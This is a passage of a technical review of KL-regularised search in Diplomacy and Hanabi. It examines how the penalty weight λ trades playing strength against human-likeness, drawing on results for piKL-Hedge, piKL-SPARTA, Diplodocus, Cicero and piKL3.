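The standard errors are 1.4 to 1.7 points in the middle column and 0.2 to 0.9 in the last. Against six human models, the score rises as λ increases to 0.001 and then falls. At λ = 0.001, the search scores 6.2 and 6.5 points more than the two unregularised searches, about two and a half times the standard error of the difference. This lead is unlikely to be chance, though picking the best of five settings slightly overstates it. The position of the peak is less certain, because the scores at λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001 differ by only 3 points.

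Jacob and colleagues measured human-likeness by using the programs to predict people's orders in 226 no-press games. Top-1 accuracy is the share of individual unit orders that a program predicts correctly, so it can get credit for part of an action. At λ = 0.1, accuracy was about the same as the human model's. At λ = 0.001, it was about 6 points higher than for unregularised search. The accuracy axis in the chart they showed at a 2022 conference runs from 40% to 52.5%, so unregularised search is at most about 12 points less accurate than the human model, and λ = 0.001 avoids about half of that loss or more.

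On these two measures, search with λ = 0.001 dominates the unregularised searches. Searches with the two smaller values of λ are also less human-like than search with λ = 0.001, and no stronger. The useful range is from λ = 0.1 to λ = 0.001. As λ decreases over that range, the score rises by 31.6 points and accuracy falls by several points. At λ = 0.1, search is stronger than the human model alone and about as accurate.

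Jacob and colleagues describe the program's score at λ = 0.1 as about 1.4 times that of the human model, based on the 14.3% that another copy of the human model would average in the program's seat. The published score of 21.1% is 1.48 times that share, with a standard error of about 0.1. The six human models in the same games divide the remaining 78.9% and average 13.2% each, so the program scores about 1.6 times as much as its average opponent.

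The score rises from 14.3% to 21.1% with no loss of accuracy, but this is less than a fifth of the way to 52.7%. The tested values of λ are a factor of ten apart, and the score more than doubles between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. A value in between, such as 0.03, might add a good deal of strength with little loss of accuracy.

In chess and Go, moderate search predicted people better than the human model did. Jacob and colleagues report no such improvement in Diplomacy, where search at λ = 0.1 only matches the human model's accuracy at every player rating. All the searches predict strong players better than weak ones. But because accuracy at λ = 0.1 follows the human model's so closely, strong players are probably just more predictable, and the pattern is weak evidence on whether search imitates their calculation. The sweep did not include any λ above 0.1, so it could have missed a small improvement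 there. The regularised search also did better than the unregularised ones on cross-entropy.

### Results in a mixed pool

Six copies of the same network are an unusual set of opponents. Jacob and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they filled all seven seats at random from a pool of eight programs:

- three networks that imitate people: their own human model, the one behind SearchBot, and an older one called DipNet
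- a version of DipNet with further training by reinforcement learning
- the unregularised searches SearchBot and RMBot
- BRBot, a program by Gray and colleagues that searches for the best reply to human-like opponents
- one version of piKL-Hedge

They repeated the test for each value of λ, and once with ordinary Hedge in place of piKL-Hedge.

| λ | Score of piKL-Hedge | Score of RMBot in the same pool | Difference |
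|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.6% | 36.8% | −21.2 |
| 0.01 | 29.9% | 31.7% | −1.8 |
| 0.001 | 32.9% | 31.3% | +1.6 |
| 0.0001 | 31.8% | 31.8% | 0.0 |
| 0.00001 | 31.9% | 32.2% | −0.3 |
| 0 (Hedge) | 31.7% | 32.2% | −0.5 |

Each row comes from a different pool, because the version being tested is one of the eight programs. That version can also fill several seats in a game, and a given copy meets at least one other in 55% of its games. At λ = 0.1 the tested version is weak, so the other programs score higher, and RMBot scores 5 points more than in most of the other pools. Comparing each version with RMBot in the same pool partly corrects for this.

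Jacob and colleagues point out that λ = 0.001 has the highest score in its pool, but its lead over RMBot is only 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 1 point. Its lead over Hedge, in the other pool, is 1.2 points with a similar error. The mixed pools are good evidence that λ = 0.1 is too large for strong play, but they show no clear peak below 0.01. In that range, 0.001 still looks best because it is at least as strong as the alternatives and more human-like.

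SearchBot's published score of 36.1% in the pool at λ = 0.1 is probably a misprint. It would bring the sum of the eight average scores to 134.5%, but the sum should be about 114%, as it is in the other pools. A score of about 16% would fit.

### A costlier search

All these results come from a low-compute version of the search, which applies the value network immediately after the current turn. Gray and colleagues used the human model to simulate two more rounds of movement before applying the value network. They also considered up to 50 candidate actions instead of 30, but ran 256 iterations instead of 512. Jacob and colleagues tested piKL-Hedge with these more compute-intensive settings at λ = 0.001, always against six copies of one opponent.

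| Six copies of | SearchBot | piKL-Hedge, cheap search | piKL-Hedge, costlier search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 51.1% | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| DipNet with reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 31.4% | 33.3% |
| SearchBot's human model | 52.7% | 50.3% | 58.1% |
| BRBot | 17.2% | 19.2% | 23.6% |
| SearchBot | 14.3% (equal share) | 16.6% | 20.3% |

Searching with more compute adds between 1.9 and 7.8 points, and 4.6 on average. The standard error of each gain is about 2 to 2.5 points, so the gains against some opponents are uncertain, but all five are positive. At these settings piKL-Hedge also outscores SearchBot against every opponent except the version of DipNet trained by reinforcement learning. Part of that advantage comes from better networks, so it doesn't measure the effect of the penalty.

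In tree search, a larger budget lowers λ unless c_puct rises with it. In piKL-Hedge, λ is set explicitly, and this comparison holds it constant. The comparison shows that better search can add strength at the same λ. It does not show how human-likeness changes, because Jacob and colleagues did not report accuracies for the search that used more compute. They also did not repeat the sweep with that search, so its best λ could be different.

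### Why strength peaks at a small penalty

If a program has accurate values and knows how its opponents behave, a penalty can only weaken it. The peak at λ = 0.001 must therefore come from some error in the unregularised search.

#### Opponents who play like people

Unregularised search predicts that the other six players will also search for their best result, but in the sweep those players are copies of the human model. Because the search applies the penalty to every player, a larger λ improves the prediction of their orders but also limits how far the program can exploit those predictions. At λ = 0.1 the predictions should be very good, but the program can hardly use them, while at λ = 0 it can choose freely but wrongly predicts how its opponents will play. These two effects would produce a peak between these values even if the value network were perfect.

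BRBot can be used to separate the two effects. Its λ is effectively infinite for the opponents and zero for itself, since it looks for the best reply to the human model with no penalty on its own policy. Against six copies of SearchBot's human model, BRBot scored 69.3% and SearchBot 52.7%. Against six copies of DipNet, a different network trained on human games, BRBot scored 67.3% and SearchBot 51.1%. Predicting human-like opponents correctly added 16 or 17 points in these games, far more than the 6 points that the best λ adds over unregularised search.

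BRBot does worse against programs that search. One BRBot among six SearchBots scored 11.1%, less than an equal share, while one SearchBot among six BRBots scored 17.2%. A moderate λ compromises between the two programs' assumptions.

#### Many possible equilibria

A game like Diplomacy can have many equilibria, and a policy from one may fail against players following another. Suppose two neighbours each gain 10 points if they both attack in the north or both in the south, and nothing otherwise. By custom, 80% of people go north. Both choices are equilibria, and unregularised Hedge, which starts from equal probabilities, is equally likely to settle on either. If it settles on the south and the neighbour is a typical person, the program gains 2 points on average instead of 8. The KL penalty pushes the search towards the north from the start. Here, a λ of 5 points is enough to remove the southern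 equilibrium.

Gray and colleagues found some evidence that separate runs of the search reach compatible solutions, rather than settling on an arbitrary equilibrium each time. They ran regret matching twice on the same positions and averaged the two sets of policies. The averages were about as close to equilibrium as the policies from a single run. But both runs used the same candidate actions and value estimates, so their agreement doesn't mean that people would choose the same equilibrium.

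The mismatch is much worse for DORA, a program that never learned from people, than for the unregularised searches in the sweep, which still score over 46% against six human models. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, which starts from random networks and learns by playing against itself, with an equilibrium search on every turn. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* reports that DORA does very well with copies of itself but poorly among six human-like agents.

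#### Errors in the values

The value network learned from human games, so it may overrate actions that lead to positions people rarely reach, and a small λ makes the search favour overrated actions, as in the earlier example with three moves. Sampling adds further error. If the difference in value between two actions varies by 2 points from one sample to the next (again an assumed figure), the average over 512 iterations has an error of about 0.09 points, close to the 0.1-point difference at which the search starts to respond when λ is 0.001. For smaller values of λ, this noise could determine which of several similarly valued actions the search chooses.

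At λ = 0.001, the search that uses more computation calculates better and makes the program stronger. This is consistent with errors in the values, but a program with no harmful peak could benefit just as much from deeper search.

#### What the results can separate

The choice of opponents seems to matter more than the quality of the values. The advantage of λ = 0.001 over Hedge shrinks from 6.2 points against human models to 1.2 in the mixed pools. If bad estimates were the main cause, a small λ should do harm against all opponents, and perhaps more in the mixed pools, where fewer players follow human habits and the positions are likely to be less familiar to the value network. The games with one human model against six programs also show no peak, although the human model scores so little in them that a small difference would be hard to see.

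This evidence is suggestive at best, given the margins of error, and value errors could still contribute. The results also can't distinguish between people who follow a different equilibrium and people who follow none and simply make mistakes. In both cases the search mispredicts them and BRBot would do well against their imitations. Jacob and colleagues always used the same λ for everyone, but the update rule allows a separate λ for each player. Varying the program's own λ while holding the opponents' λ fixed would at least show how much of the peak comes from prediction.

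### Human influence without a penalty

The search still uses the human model when λ is zero. The model generates all the candidate actions, so unregularised search picks the best of up to 30 actions that people might plausibly choose, and it can't find a brilliant set of orders that no person would think of. The values also come from human games.

Search can still add a lot of strength under this restriction. Gray and colleagues found that SearchBot far outscored its human model against six copies of DipNet even when it considered only two actions per turn. Much of the benefit of search in Diplomacy apparently comes from avoiding the worse of a few natural moves, as it does in chess.

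The restriction also keeps accuracy up, so the measured curve understates how far strong play can depart from human play. Jacob and colleagues tested two programs trained through self-play on the same prediction task. DORA, which can discover actions for itself, predicted 29.1% of people's orders, and HumanDNVI-NPU, whose training starts from human games, predicted 37.8%. Both are below 40%, where the chart of the sweep begins. The gap can't be attributed to the candidate actions alone, because these programs also learned their own values.

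DORA's poor results among human-like agents suggest that it would do worse than λ = 0.001 on both measures. A search that kept the human-trained values but considered any legal action would better test what the restriction contributes. It might find stronger orders, but it would also have many more chances to choose an action that the value network overrates.

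## Hanabi: changing the weight on the human model

Hanabi partners share one score and communicate largely through their choice of moves. A program that departs from human habits can mislead a human partner and misread that partner's moves. Jacob and colleagues found that, as in Diplomacy, a small penalty for departing from the human model made their Hanabi program stronger and far more human-like than no penalty did.

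### The game and its conventions

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees only the partner's. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight tokens to give a hint, which points out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. The team regains a token when it discards a card or completes a stack. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and scores zero if it loses all three.

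Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, which is too few to identify both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it needs. Players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If a player learns on the first turn that one of their cards is red, it is probably a red 1, because the partner would have little reason to point out any other red card so early. The absence of a hint is also informative, since a partner who discards instead of giving a hint probably sees nothing ready to play.

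These readings are conventions that work only if both partners share them. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, measured how much they matter to experienced players. For each of 9,017 plays in 425 human games, they calculated the chance that the card would not fit, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The plays failed 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. Conventions may not explain all of this gap, because a partner who simply prefers to hint at playable cards would also produce some gap. Casual players may rely on conventions less, since players on this website learn a published system of them.

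A team can also score well with conventions that people don't use. Fukushima and Puphal made the same calculation for programs trained without human games. The most advanced program averaged 24.2 points, compared with 18.5 in the human games, but its plays beat the literal prediction by 21.7 percentage points, less than human plays did. The main difference was in hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. After colour hints of this kind, human plays beat the prediction by 61 percentage points and the program's plays by only 14. The program would probably miss the meaning of many such hints from a person.

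### How SPARTA searches

Tree search doesn't suit Hanabi because players don't know their own cards. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a different search method, SPARTA. It starts from a "blueprint", a policy that all the players have agreed to follow. In the simplest version, one player searches for improvements while the others keep to the blueprint.

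The searching program keeps a list of the hands it could be holding. After each move by the partner, it works out what the blueprint would have done on seeing each hand, and deletes the hands for which the blueprint would have made a different move. For example, if the blueprint always points out a playable 1 and the partner has just discarded, the program deletes every hand with a playable 1.

On its turn, the program draws hands from the list and, for each legal action, simulates the rest of the game with both players following the blueprint. Each simulated game is called a rollout, and an action's value is the average result of its rollouts. The program plays the action with the highest value.

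Lerer and colleagues prove that this search can't lower the expected score below the blueprint's, apart from an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts. The guarantee holds only if the partner follows the blueprint. If both players search independently, each interprets the other's moves using a policy the other no longer follows. Lerer and colleagues report that such teams performed poorly. Their solution was a joint search in which each player reproduces the partner's calculations, but this takes much more computation.

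### Adding the penalty

In piKL-SPARTA, Jacob and colleagues used the human model as the blueprint and changed how the program chooses its action. It now uses the closed form given earlier, which multiplies the human model's probability for each action by exp(Q/λ), where Q is that action's average result in the rollouts.

Jacob and colleagues collected 240,954 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. They kept 4,000 for testing and 1,000 for validation, and trained the human model on the rest. People scored 15.88 points on average in the training games.

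SPARTA's exact list of hands can fail with human partners, because the human model describes an average player and a real person may make a move that the model never would. The program would then delete every hand on its list and have nothing left to search. Jacob and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network that guesses the program's own cards one at a time, from the oldest to the newest. The idea comes from *Learned Belief Search* (2021), which used it to reduce the computation that search needs. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, consider this method critical for play with people, because the network can often still make sensible guesses after a move that the human model did not predict.

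The program divides 10,000 rollouts per move equally among the legal actions. A player has at most 20 legal actions (five plays, five discards and ten hints), so each gets at least 500 rollouts. The program rejects any guessed hand that contradicts what both players know, and if no hand remains, it uses the human model instead.

In Hanabi, λ is measured in points of the final score. Values can range from −25 to 25, because losing the last life forfeits the points already scored, so useful settings of λ are much larger than in Diplomacy. Suppose a team with one life left would normally finish on about 20 points, and a tempting play has an even chance of losing that life. The play lowers the expected score by about 10 points. The search cuts the odds of choosing it over a safe action by a factor of 2.7 at λ = 10, and by a factor of about 150 at λ = 2. If two hints differ in value by half a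 point, λ = 2 changes the odds between them by only 28%. A moderate λ can therefore remove disastrous plays with little effect on most signalling habits.

### The measured curve

Jacob and colleagues measured human-likeness as top-1 accuracy on the test games. To measure strength, they ran 4,000 games at each setting. Both players searched independently and sampled their moves from the regularised policy.

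| λ | Top-1 accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| human model alone | 63.63% | 8.81 |
| 50 | 63.68% | – |
| 20 | 63.71% | – |
| 10 | 63.68% | 15.23 |
| 5 | 63.50% | 18.65 |
| 2 | 62.44% | 21.63 |
| 1 | 60.22% | 22.60 |
| 0.5 | 56.04% | 23.11 |
| 0 (unregularised) | 25.30% | 20.23 |

The standard errors are about 0.2 percentage points for accuracy and at most 0.15 points for the scores. Accuracy is nearly flat from the human model down to λ = 5. Unlike in chess and Go, there is no clear sign that search predicts people better than the human model, because the small gains at λ = 10, 20 and 50 are within the margin of error. Even so, at λ = 10 the score is 6.4 points higher than the human model's, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

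Unregularised search is a dominated point. With λ at 0.5, 1 or 2, the program scores higher and matches people's moves more than twice as often. Among the settings with both measurements, the Pareto frontier runs from λ = 10 to λ = 0.5, and the exchange rate along it changes enormously:

| Step | Score gained | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Accuracy lost per point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
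| λ = 10 to 5 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| λ = 5 to 2 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| λ = 2 to 1 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| λ = 1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 8.2 |

From the human model to λ = 2, the score rises by 12.8 points and accuracy falls by 1.2 percentage points, or about one extra mismatch in 84 moves. From λ = 2 to λ = 0.5, the score rises by 1.5 points and accuracy falls by 6.4 percentage points. For each point of score gained, accuracy falls more than 40 times as much in the second step as in the first. By these figures, there is little reason to go below λ = 2 if human-likeness matters at all.

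Accuracy drops most between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0, from 56% to 25%, probably because many actions in Hanabi are worth almost the same. A player may hold several useless cards to discard, or be able to point out the same card by colour or by rank. People settle such choices by convention, and even a small penalty makes the program follow those conventions.

With no penalty, random error in the rollouts can decide these choices. The published standard error for the human model implies that its scores vary by about 9.5 points from game to game. If rollouts vary as much, the average of 500 has an error of about 0.4 points, though part of this cancels out if the program tests every action on the same guessed hands. At λ = 0.5, that error changes the odds by a factor of 2.3, too little to outweigh a habit that people follow nine times out of ten. At λ = 0, it can outweigh any habit when the values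 are close. The sweep has no setting between 0.5 and 0, so the highest score might lie in that gap.

### Accuracy in high-scoring games

Search lowers prediction accuracy less in higher-scoring games. At λ = 2, accuracy is 1.2 percentage points below the human model's over all test games, 0.8 points below in games that scored at least 10, and 0.6 points below in games that scored at least 20. At λ = 0.5, the losses are 7.6, 6.4 and 5.5 points. The best setting improves on the human model by 0.08 points over all games and by about 0.15 points in each of the two higher-scoring groups.

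This resembles the chess result, in which stronger players were easier to predict with search. The evidence is weaker here because the games are grouped by outcome instead of player rating. A game that reached 20 points cannot have included three failed plays, so selecting these games removes some of the mistakes that search would fail to predict, regardless of the players' skill. Jacob and colleagues call the larger gains in these games only mildly suggestive.

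### Sampling or playing the most probable move

The human model's score of 8.81 is far below the 15.88 points that people averaged in its training games. Much of the shortfall comes from sampling, which sometimes picks very unlikely moves, as in chess and Go. Such mistakes are very damaging in Hanabi. With hypothetical error rates, a team that misplayed a card on 2% of its turns in a 60-turn game would lose all three lives about 12% of the time, and a team that misplayed on 5% would lose them 58% of the time. Random hints also do damage, because the partner reads a meaning into them.

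Jacob and colleagues repeated the matches with every player always choosing its most probable move. They also trained a separate card-guessing network on games played this way.

| λ | Both search, sampled moves | Both search, most probable move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| human model alone | 8.81 | 19.72 | 10.91 |
| 10 | 15.23 | 21.98 | 6.75 |
| 5 | 18.65 | 22.36 | 3.71 |
| 2 | 21.63 | 22.93 | 1.30 |
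| 1 | 22.60 | 23.39 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 23.11 | 23.72 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 20.23 | 19.98 | −0.25 |

This change raises the human model's score by 10.9 points without any search, which is 85% of the gain from sampled search at λ = 2. The model's top-1 accuracy stays at 63.63%. It now scores well above the average of the people it imitates. At low temperature, the weakest Maia networks also seem to outplay the people they imitate. Hsueh and Ikeda found a similar jump in strength with KataGo's human network.

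The chart in Jacob and colleagues' paper shows the sampled results, so its curve starts from the human model's 8.81 points. If the human model always played its most probable move, it would outscore sampled search at λ = 10 and λ = 5 with about the same accuracy. Much of the large gain in the first part of the curve therefore comes from removing unlikely moves, which doesn't require search.

When all the programs play their most probable move, the gain from search at λ = 2 shrinks from 12.8 points to 3.2, and the gain from the human model to the best setting shrinks from 14.3 points to 4.0. The curve keeps its shape. At λ = 10, search still adds 2.3 points, more than half of the total gain, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Lowering λ from 2 to 0.5 adds only 0.8 points, while accuracy falls by 6.4 points, as before. These results still favour moderate regularisation, but the benefit is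 far smaller than the sampled scores suggest.

Always playing the most probable move makes more sense in Hanabi than in a competitive game, because there is no opponent to exploit a predictable player and a partner can interpret predictable moves more easily. However, it removes the variety of human play. Cross-entropy would penalise that loss, but Jacob and colleagues report only top-1 accuracy for Hanabi.

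### Why unregularised search scores less

Jacob and colleagues also tested teams in which one player searched and the other followed the human model. Comparing these with teams in which both players searched helps show where unregularised search goes wrong. All the scores below are for players that choose their most probable move.

| λ | One player searches | Both players search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.45 | 21.98 |
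| 5 | 21.91 | 22.36 |
| 2 | 22.41 | 22.93 |
| 1 | 22.76 | 23.39 |
| 0.5 | 23.07 | 23.72 |
| 0 | 22.78 | 19.98 |

#### Unreliable guesses about the hidden cards

When only one player searches, the partner behaves exactly as the search assumes, yet unregularised search still scores 0.29 points less than search at λ = 0.5. Jacob and colleagues suggest that errors in guessing the cards cause this gap. The network that guesses the cards learned from games in which both players followed the human model. When a program departs from human play, it reaches situations unlike those in the training games, so the guesses and the values based on them become less reliable.

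To check the effect of the guesses, Jacob and colleagues also ran the original unregularised SPARTA, which calculates the possible hands exactly. With one player searching, it scored 23.49, 0.71 points more than the version with guessed cards, so imperfect guesses reduce playing strength at λ = 0. But the network would make some errors even in ordinary human-like games, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 0.71 points comes from departing from human play. A sweep over λ with exact hands would show this. If departing from human play is the main problem, the advantage of λ = 0.5 over λ = 0 should mostly disappear.

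#### Partners who no longer follow the human model

The loss is much larger when both players search without a penalty. Their score falls to 19.98, barely above the 19.72 that the human model gets without search. Each player still interprets the other's moves as if they came from the human model, although only about a quarter of the moves chosen by unregularised search match what people do.

Suppose one player sees that the partner holds a playable card. A person would usually point it out, but the search rates a discard slightly higher, so the player discards. The partner infers that it has nothing to play and may throw the playable card away. The discard looked harmless in the rollouts because the partner's later moves there came from the human model, but the real partner runs its own search, based on guesses that are now wrong.

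With λ at 0.5, a second searching player adds 0.65 points to the score instead of subtracting 2.80. The two players still make the same theoretically unsound assumption about each other, but the penalty keeps it close enough to true. They score 23.72 points, more than the 23.49 of the exact version with one searching player. Both versions need about the same amount of computation, because calculating the hands exactly takes up half of the exact version's computation.

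This effect is harder to see when players sample their moves. A second searching player then raises the score by 5.12 points at λ = 5 and 1.95 at λ = 0.5, largely because it replaces a partner who often blunders. At λ = 0, it lowers the score by 0.33 points, so the misunderstandings must outweigh the benefit of removing the blunders.

The network interprets the partner's moves as if they came from the human model, so its guesses get worse when the partner plays differently. The difference between 22.78 and 19.98 is the combined effect of bad guesses and wrong assumptions about the partner.

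### Self-play scores and human partners

All these scores come from games between programs, in which the partner is either a copy of the searching program or the human model. Either can be an easier partner than a person. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) note in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* that Hanabi agents trained with copies of themselves often rely on special conventions and do badly with new partners. piKL-SPARTA has less freedom to develop such conventions because it stays close to a model of human play. But when only one player searches, it has a perfect model of its partner's policy, which it would never have with a person.

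With a real partner, the best λ could well be larger than 0.5. In the games with one searching player, moving from λ = 2 to λ = 0.5 adds only 0.66 points, while 6.4% more of the program's choices differ from the human's. A few misunderstood signals could easily cancel that gain. Top-1 accuracy can't show how likely this is, because it treats an odd choice between two useless discards the same as a hint that leads the partner to play the wrong card. Hu and colleagues later tested a related program with people.

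The human model's conventions also depend on whose games it was trained on. Dizdarević and colleagues collected over 100,000 two-player games from hanab.live, another website, where players follow a shared written set of conventions. The 1,858 two-player games they released may not be typical of hanab.live, but their average score is 23.4, far above the Board Game Arena average of 15.88. A program anchored to the Board Game Arena players could match their moves closely and still misread a hint from someone who learned on hanab.live.

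## Diplomacy and Hanabi: regularised agents playing with people

The Diplomacy and Hanabi sweeps measured strength in games between programs. Later experiments had regularised agents play with people, usually at only one or two settings. These agents also improve through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program according to the results of its own games, so none of them corresponds exactly to a point on the earlier curves.

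### Drawing λ from a range

A search with a single λ predicts that all opponents are equally careful, but real players range from beginners who play by habit to experts who check every order. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* introduced DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), which replaces the fixed λ with a list of values. On every iteration of the search, the program randomly draws a λ from the list for each player and uses it in the piKL-Hedge formula. The researchers report that this works better in practice than a fixed λ.

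One reason may be that a range of λ values gives serious mistakes a higher probability than a single fixed value does. Suppose people are equally likely to choose a sound action and one that is worse by 5 percentage points, and that λ is 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 with equal probability. The worse action then has an average probability of about 10%, the same as with a fixed λ of 0.022. But people sometimes make mistakes as large as 20 points. If the action is that much worse, the fixed λ cuts its probability to about 1 in 8,000, while the range still leaves 3%, almost all of it from the draws of 0.1.

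Diplodocus, the program that uses this search, also uses different λ values for prediction and for its own play. It draws from those four values during the search, then chooses its own orders at λ = 0.0001. On the first turn it draws from higher values, between 0.01 and about 0.32, and plays at 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more like people's. The piKL-Hedge sweep used one λ for everyone, so it couldn't separate these two roles.

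By the earlier calculation for piKL-Hedge, a λ of 0.0001 has almost no effect on the choice of orders. So after the first turn, any resemblance between Diplodocus and a human player must come mainly from its networks and its predictions of the other players.

### Training with the penalty

Training follows the method of DORA, the program that learned Diplomacy without human games, with two main changes. The networks start with weights learned from human games, and DiL-piKL replaces the unregularised search on every turn. The human model in the penalty stays fixed, so it keeps pulling play towards human habits throughout training.

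The researchers trained two versions. Diplodocus-Low drew λ from 0.0001 and 0.1 during training, and Diplodocus-High from 0.01 and 0.1. The names refer only to the λ used in training, because both versions use the same values of λ when they play.

This kind of training also improves the value estimates. A stalemate line in Diplomacy is a defence that holds as long as the defenders give accurate orders. The human model blunders too often to hold it, so value estimates based on its play are too low for the defenders. Players in regularised self-play remain fairly human-like but blunder less.

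Most of the benefit seems to come from training with the penalty rather than adding it during play. With networks trained only on human games, DiL-piKL did little or no better than ordinary Hedge in a pool of programs, which agrees with the small differences Jacob and colleagues found in their mixed pools. With networks trained using DiL-piKL, the same search scored much higher than Hedge.

### The Diplodocus tournament

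The researchers tested four programs in 200 online games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The people knew that one of the seven players was a program but not which one. They earned an hourly wage instead of prizes, which reduced the incentive to collude.

Besides the two versions of Diplodocus, the tournament included DORA and a new program called BRBot. Like Gray and colleagues' earlier BRBot, it looks for the best reply to the human model, but it learns that reply through reinforcement learning. Each program played 50 games. The ranks below cover the 43 players, human or program, that played at least five games.

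| Program | Average score | Elo | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 181 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | −20 | 32 |

The margins are one standard error. Diplodocus-High scored 27%, while the six people in its games averaged about 12% each. A person with 13 games came second by Elo, with an average score of 25% and a standard error of 6 points. Only two people had higher average scores than both versions of Diplodocus, and they played three games between them. The results put Diplodocus at least at the level of the expert players in this group, but they don't show that it is better than the best of them.

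Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High are too close to rank. Their scores differ by 1 point, with a standard error of about 5.7 points. The gap of 29 Elo points is just as uncertain, because an error of 4 points in each score corresponds to roughly 50 Elo points in the difference. In a separate test in a pool of programs, the order reversed. Diplodocus-Low scored 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%, each with a standard error of 1 point. Both results are consistent with the two training ranges being equally good. The ranges also share the value 0.1, so the experiment was not a strong test of λ.

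The lead over BRBot is also within the margin of error in the human games. It is much clearer in the pool of programs, where BRBot scored 18%, but that pool may favour Diplodocus because five of its eight fixed programs also use DiL-piKL.

DORA is the only program in the tournament that clearly did worse, scoring 14 points less than Diplodocus-High, almost three times the standard error. DORA trains without a penalty and without human games, so the tournament can't show which difference matters more. The pool of programs provides a better comparison because it included DNVI, which starts from networks trained on human games and then trains without a penalty. DNVI scored 15%, against 13% for DORA and 28% or 29% for Diplodocus. Starting from human play apparently helps little if later training has no penalty for moving away from it.

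### Was Diplodocus human-like?

The researchers tracked how well each program's policy network predicted people's orders in about 630 games left out of the human model's training. Accuracy remained high for Diplodocus-High as its score improved, while DORA and DNVI moved away from human play and did far worse in both accuracy and score.

The orders that people faced in the tournament probably matched human orders less often than these accuracies indicate. The accuracies are for the policy network, which learns to reproduce the search at a randomly drawn λ. In both versions, half of its training comes from λ = 0.1, where play is very human-like. During a game, the network only proposes candidate actions, and the search chooses among them at λ = 0.0001.

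Three expert players gave more direct evidence about the tournament games. Each reviewed seven games by every program without knowing which program had played them. Two named Diplodocus-High as the most human-like and one named Diplodocus-Low. One might expect this order from Diplodocus-High's higher training range, but if each expert had picked between the two at random, a two-to-one split would have occurred 75% of the time.

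The experts also disagreed about Diplodocus-Low's strength. One called it "exceptional" and another "very weak", perhaps partly because each saw a different set of games. The expert who found it the most human-like also noticed strong moves that a person would be unlikely to make.

All three experts criticised how BRBot tried to cooperate. One described it as signalling friendship to everyone at once, and the other two saw support orders with no clear purpose. BRBot trained against a fixed human model, so it may have learned signals that influence the model but not a real player. Training with a penalty for orders that people rarely give should make such habits less likely.

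### Cicero and the effect of dialogue

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which combines regularised planning with a language model to play the full game, including negotiation.

Cicero predicts every player's orders from the board and the conversations, weighing how strong each action is against how likely people are to choose it. It then picks its own orders and passes the plan to the language model, which writes messages that fit the plan. The policy and value networks used for planning were trained through self-play with a penalty for departing from human behaviour.

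Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league between August and October 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Diplodocus-High also scored a little over twice the average of the people in its games, but against different opponents and under different rules.

Cicero's result provides little evidence about the curve of strength against human-likeness. It sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, and good messages can win allies for a program with mediocre tactics. No version of Cicero with a different λ or without dialogue played in the league for comparison. The result still shows that a program with this kind of planning can cooperate with people who are free to question its plans and turn against it.

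### The three-step Hanabi method

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues tested piKL3 with human partners. The method applies the KL penalty at three stages, with a different λ at each.

1. **Improve the human model.** The program generates 250,000 games in which both players search with a penalty for departing from the original human model. Each player's λ comes from one of four bell curves, centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10 points, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the centre. A new network learns to imitate these games. It receives the centre as an input, so it can represent players of different strengths.
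2. **Train a partner for it.** A second network learns by reinforcement learning to play well with the improved model, with a λ of 0.1.
3. **Search during the game.** The program runs 5,000 rollouts per move with a λ of 2 and plays the move with the best balance of value and penalty. This time the penalty is for departing from the network trained in the second step.

The first step addresses the weakness of imitation. The original human model scores 19.72 with a copy of itself when it always plays its most probable move. The improved model scores 21.81 with its λ input set to 10, and 22.66 with it set to 1. The piKL-SPARTA search scored 21.98 and 23.39 at those values, so the improved model reproduces most of the gain without searching. Generating the games took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors.

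The main results include accuracy on human moves only for the original model, at 63.63%. The earlier sweep allows a rough estimate for the improved model. Across λ = 10, 5, 2 and 1, the search matched an average of 62.5% of people's moves. A network trained to copy these games, with equal numbers from each setting, should therefore predict people's moves about one percentage point less accurately than the original, though it would probably be more accurate with its λ input set to 10 than to 1.

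In the second step, λ mostly breaks ties. If people choose one hint ten times as often as another, the rarer hint has to be worth at least 0.23 points more before the program prefers it. This discourages signals that work on the model but would confuse a person.

The third step guards against the very bad moves that the trained network may make when a human partner takes the game into situations not seen in training. A few simulated games usually reveal them. The λ of 2 in this step isn't comparable with λ = 2 on the piKL-SPARTA curve, because the penalty is no longer defined directly in terms of human play.

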